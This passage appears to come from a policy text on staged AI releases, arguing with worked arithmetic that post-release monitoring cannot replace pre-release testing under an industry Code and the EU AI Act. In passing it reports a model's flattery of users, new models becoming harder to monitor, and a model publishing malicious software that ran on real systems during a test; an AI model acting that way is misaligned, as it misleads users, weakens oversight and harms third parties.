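A developer can reduce the harm from undetected faults by starting with few users. The Code gives staged access as an example of a safeguard, in which a developer might begin with vetted users and admit more as monitoring results come in.

Suppose a system will eventually have 10 million uses a day, and the developer starts with 1% of them, or 100,000. A fault that affects one use in 10,000 will occur about ten times on the first day instead of 1,000 times. A fault that affects one use in a million will occur about once every ten days, so the developer would have to wait a month for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Many companies expand a release within days, which is only long enough to find the more common faults.

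Early users also need to resemble later ones, because security experts will find different problems from teenagers who use the model for homework. And someone has to recognise the faults. During limited releases, OpenAI missed the flattery in GPT-4o and Anthropic missed its server faults, because neither company's measurements revealed the problem. A developer should therefore decide beforehand what it will measure and which result will stop it from expanding the release.

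Staged release works only if the developer can reverse it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restore the previous version. A developer cannot do this once people have downloaded the model's files, so the Code suggests withholding them at first.

In the EU, a provider must test a system before the first stage of a staged release. The Act's definition of placing a system on the market covers its first supply for commercial distribution or use, even free of charge. A provider that sells the ranker to three employers as a trial must therefore complete its conformity assessment first, unless it uses the separate rules for real-world tests.

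### Whether monitoring can replace testing before release

Monitoring has real advantages over testing. It uses real cases instead of a forecast of them, covers changes that happen after release, and can draw on far more data than any laboratory. A developer might reasonably argue that it should release a product early, watch it closely and fix whatever goes wrong. Whether this is acceptable depends on how many people a fault will affect before the developer corrects it:

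number affected = uses per day × failure rate × days until the fix

If a chatbot gives 10 million answers a day and garbles a table in one of every 1,000, users will see 10,000 garbled tables a day. They will complain at once, and most can get a correct table by asking again. If the developer fixes the fault within a day, it will do little harm, and months of testing to prevent it would probably cost more than they saved.

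The same reasoning fails when the harm is irreversible. If a system is used about 10 million times a day and one use in 10 million leads to a death, about one person will die each day. The first sign of the fault will be a death, so even perfect monitoring could prevent only the later ones.

It also fails when the harm is hidden, because many days may pass before the fix. A hiring system that marks down applicants from one ethnic group could run for years before anyone compared the results. Some models may also become harder to monitor. Uuk notes that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that this is happening with new frontier models.

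Some harms happen too fast for people to stop. The malicious software package that Mythos 5 published during a test ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. A weekly error rate or a two-day reporting deadline would have come too late to stop it. Automatic blocks can act quickly enough, but the developer has to test them before release to know that they work.

Monitoring also depends on earlier tests for its baseline. A control chart detects changes, so if the ranker misreads 6% of résumés from its first day, the provider may take 6% as normal and never receive an alarm. To recognise the fault, the provider needs to know that the ranker misread only 2% in testing.
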